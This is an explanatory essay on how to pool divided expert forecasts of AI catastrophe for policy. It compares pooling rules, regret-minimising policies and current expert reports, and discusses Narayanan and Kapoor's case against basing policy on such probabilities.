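These results may not apply to forecasts of extinction. When individual answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean usually differ by no more than about three percentage points, so a rule can score best on such questions without being properly tested on probabilities as low as 0.1%. Geopolitical forecasters may also have more separate sources of information than AI experts do, in which case extremising would work less well for AI risk than these results suggest.

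Errors about very unlikely events hardly show up in a track record either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with a squared-error score.

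The same problem affects pooling rules. Suppose one rule gives a 10% chance of a certain kind of catastrophe and another gives 1.6%. Across thirty independent risks of that kind, we would expect about three catastrophes if the first rule were right and most likely none if the second were. The outcomes would then be evidence about which rule is more accurate, but nobody will ever have such a record for human extinction.

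### Two panels with the same mean

Without a record, it helps to see what each rule does to a divided panel. Five of Panel A's ten members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other five put it at 20%. Panel B's ten members give a continuum of answers: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 2, 5, 8, 12, 18, 22 and 32.1%. Both panels have a mean of 10.05%.

Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss. In the standard model that Tammet and colleagues use, the measure is worthwhile if the probability of the loss exceeds 5%, which is the cost divided by the loss.

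| Rule | Panel A | Panel B | Take the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.05% | 10.05% | Yes for both |
| Median | Any value from 0.1% to 20% | 6.5% | Unclear for A, yes for B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 3.9% | No for both |
| Extremised geometric mean, *a* = 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | No for both |

For panel B, the decision depends on the pooling rule, even though the ten answers are the same whichever rule is used. An official who tried all four rules before announcing one could justify either decision, so governments should choose the rule before they see the forecasts. A vote wouldn't help, because exactly half of each panel puts the risk above 5%.

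Panel A's median is the midpoint, 10.05%, only by convention, because any value between 0.1% and 20% has five members on each side. An eleventh member could move the median anywhere in that range. If that person said 3%, the median would be 3%, and if they joined the sceptics, it would be 0.1%. In panel B, an eleventh member could move the median only as far as 5% or 8%.

A median can be this fragile with real data too. Adamczewski reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey and plotted the probabilities that researchers gave to machines being able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100. Many were near zero and many others near 100%, a pattern he calls extremely polarised. These forecasts are about when machines will be able to do the work, not how dangerous they would be, and the probabilities come from curves he fitted to three answers per person. When the question was about tasks instead of occupations,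 there was no strong split.

The mean is the natural rule for expected harm if you think the members are equally likely to be right. In a world of eight billion people, a member who gives extinction a 20% chance expects 1.6 billion deaths, and one who gives it 0.1% expects 8 million. The ten members' figures average 804 million for either panel. A government that used the geometric mean would instead plan for 125 million deaths on panel A's advice and 310 million on panel B's.

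However, the mean gives sceptics very little influence. Panel A's five worried members supply 99.5% of its mean, so if the sceptics all changed their answers to one in a million, the result would still be 10%. The geometric mean can give sceptics too much influence. If panel B's most sceptical member went from 0.1% to one in a billion, the pooled figure would drop from 3.9% to 1.0%, and if that person answered zero, it would be zero. Surveys of the public have shown that the tiny probabilities people give can depend heavily on how they are asked.

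Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean on AI Impacts' data because too many of the fitted probabilities were practically 0% or 100%. Replacing those values with less extreme ones makes the answer depend on the cut-off. To bring the geometric mean close to the ordinary mean, he had to replace everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%.

Nobody on panel A believes the risk is close to 10.05% or 1.6%. These figures can still help with planning, just as a casino can plan around a die's average roll of 3.5, which no single roll produces. But a minister who said "our experts put the risk at 10%" would misdescribe all ten members of panel A. The same statement about panel B would be roughly true of the members at 8% and 12%.

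### Reporting more than one number

The simplest addition is a range. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the answers, and is far more confident of this advice than of his choice between the mean and the median. The middle half runs from 0.1% to 20% for panel A and from 1% to 18% for panel B. A minister who saw only those ranges might think the panels were much alike, so a report should also give the number of people who answered between the low and high groups. Five members of panel B answered between 1% and 15%, and no member of panel A did. The minister still could not tell from the range or the count whether to act.

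Reporting results by group shows where some of the disagreement lies. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP how likely an AI-driven event was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. But a decision-maker then has to choose which group to believe, and may choose the one with the most convenient answer. The groups that are easy to label may also not be the ones that disagree most.

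Conditional forecasts, such as LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what would follow. They can also help with ordinary planning. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A police force could plan for the lower figure and prepare to expand.

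The drawback is that somebody still has to judge how likely each scenario is, or wait to find out. Waiting works if the government can decide in advance how it will respond to a particular warning sign, and if the sign appears early enough to leave time to act.

A government can also look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever forecast is right. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and there are three policy options. A policy's expected loss is its cost plus 1,000 times the remaining probability of catastrophe. Its regret is how much greater that loss is than the best option's under the same forecast.

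| Policy | Cost | Cut in risk | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Modest package | 5 | 40% | 5.6 | 125 | 25 |
| Drastic package | 60 | 80% | 60.2 | 100 | 59.2 |

The modest package has the smallest worst-case regret. It is also the best option at any risk from 1.25% to 13.75%. That range includes the mean and the geometric mean of both panels, so officials who disagree about which of those two rules to use could still agree on the policy. The choice of rule matters most when there is no intermediate option.

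Yet nobody on panel A would choose the modest package. The five sceptics would do nothing, and the other five would choose the drastic package. On panel B, three members would do nothing, four would choose the modest package and three the drastic one. A policy that suits the whole range can therefore have real support if some experts hold views in the middle, but it can satisfy nobody if none do.

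This approach also has drawbacks. If the worried half of panel A is right, the modest package does 25 units worse than the drastic one. The result also depends on the most extreme answers the government takes seriously. If one more member said 90%, the drastic package would have the smallest worst-case regret.

### How official and expert reports do it now

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the main official attempt to summarise what experts know about AI risk. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them.

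Bengio and colleagues often handle disagreement by describing several possibilities. Their executive summary calls it plausible that AI progress will slow or level off by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically, and doesn't say which is most likely. They make no specific policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This approach lets people with very different views sign the same document, but it doesn't give a finance ministry the probabilities it would need to calculate the expected cost of a catastrophe.

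For this edition, the team also drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bengio says in his foreword that the aim was to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights "if-then" safety commitments, in which a company or government promises a specific response if an AI system is found to have a dangerous ability. Conditional forecasts are well suited to such commitments.

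Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study reports a mean and an interval for each risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean is 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average, not how widely their views ranged. If a hundred people had rated this risk, an interval that narrow would be compatible with a standard deviation of about 24 points, so many answers could have been near zero and many others above 40%.

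Saeri and colleagues also present 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks above or below it. They didn't intend it as a threshold for government action.

AI Impacts' earlier charts of when AI will outperform people showed a random selection of individual answers behind the pooled curve. Adamczewski's version instead shades the range covering the middle half of answers, and AI Impacts plans to use his code in future. He suggests a summary of a sentence or two that makes the disagreement clear: the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and the middle half of answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

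### Should these probabilities inform policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, even carefully pooled ones. Car insurers can estimate risks by counting past accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to use in this way. Astronomers can work out how often huge asteroids hit the Earth from how often small ones do, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses that nobody can check against a track record.

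Pooling can't fix this if the guesses share a bias. If each expert's error has the same variance and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, then

variance of the mean's error = variance of one expert's error × ( *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n* )

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance by 45%, and averaging a million would reduce it by only 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts share an upward bias, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive.

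They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people a justification they could reasonably accept for restricting what they may do, and that "a forecaster felt that it was 10%" doesn't qualify. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a fifth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.5%, so a government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder to challenge. The government doesn't need a precise estimate, only a judgement about whether the chance is above 0.5%. Eight of panel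 B's ten members think it is.

This reply works against someone who rejects a measure because of its cost, but it is weaker against the argument from legitimacy. A court may acquit a defendant because the evidence is too weak to justify punishment, without declaring that the person is probably innocent. A government could likewise decline to ban something without implying that the danger is small. This argument is a much better defence for refusing a ban than for refusing to fund research or testing, because such funding restricts people far less.

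Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also depend on a judgement about risk. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction. One of their readers asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees, but thinks the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

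Their test is stricter than minimising regret. At a risk of 0.1%, the modest package in the table costs 5 units and prevents only 0.4 units of expected harm, so it would pass only if it had other benefits worth at least 4.6 units, such as fewer everyday software failures. Many testing and reporting rules might well have such benefits, but a pause in AI development would be much less likely to pass.

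Another reader raises a problem that no pooling rule can solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone expected governments to deflect it, forecasters would put the chance of a collision near zero, but governments would still need to deflect it. A low p(doom) can be similarly misleading if the experts assumed the government would act. The government therefore needs each expert's probability both with and without the measure it is considering.
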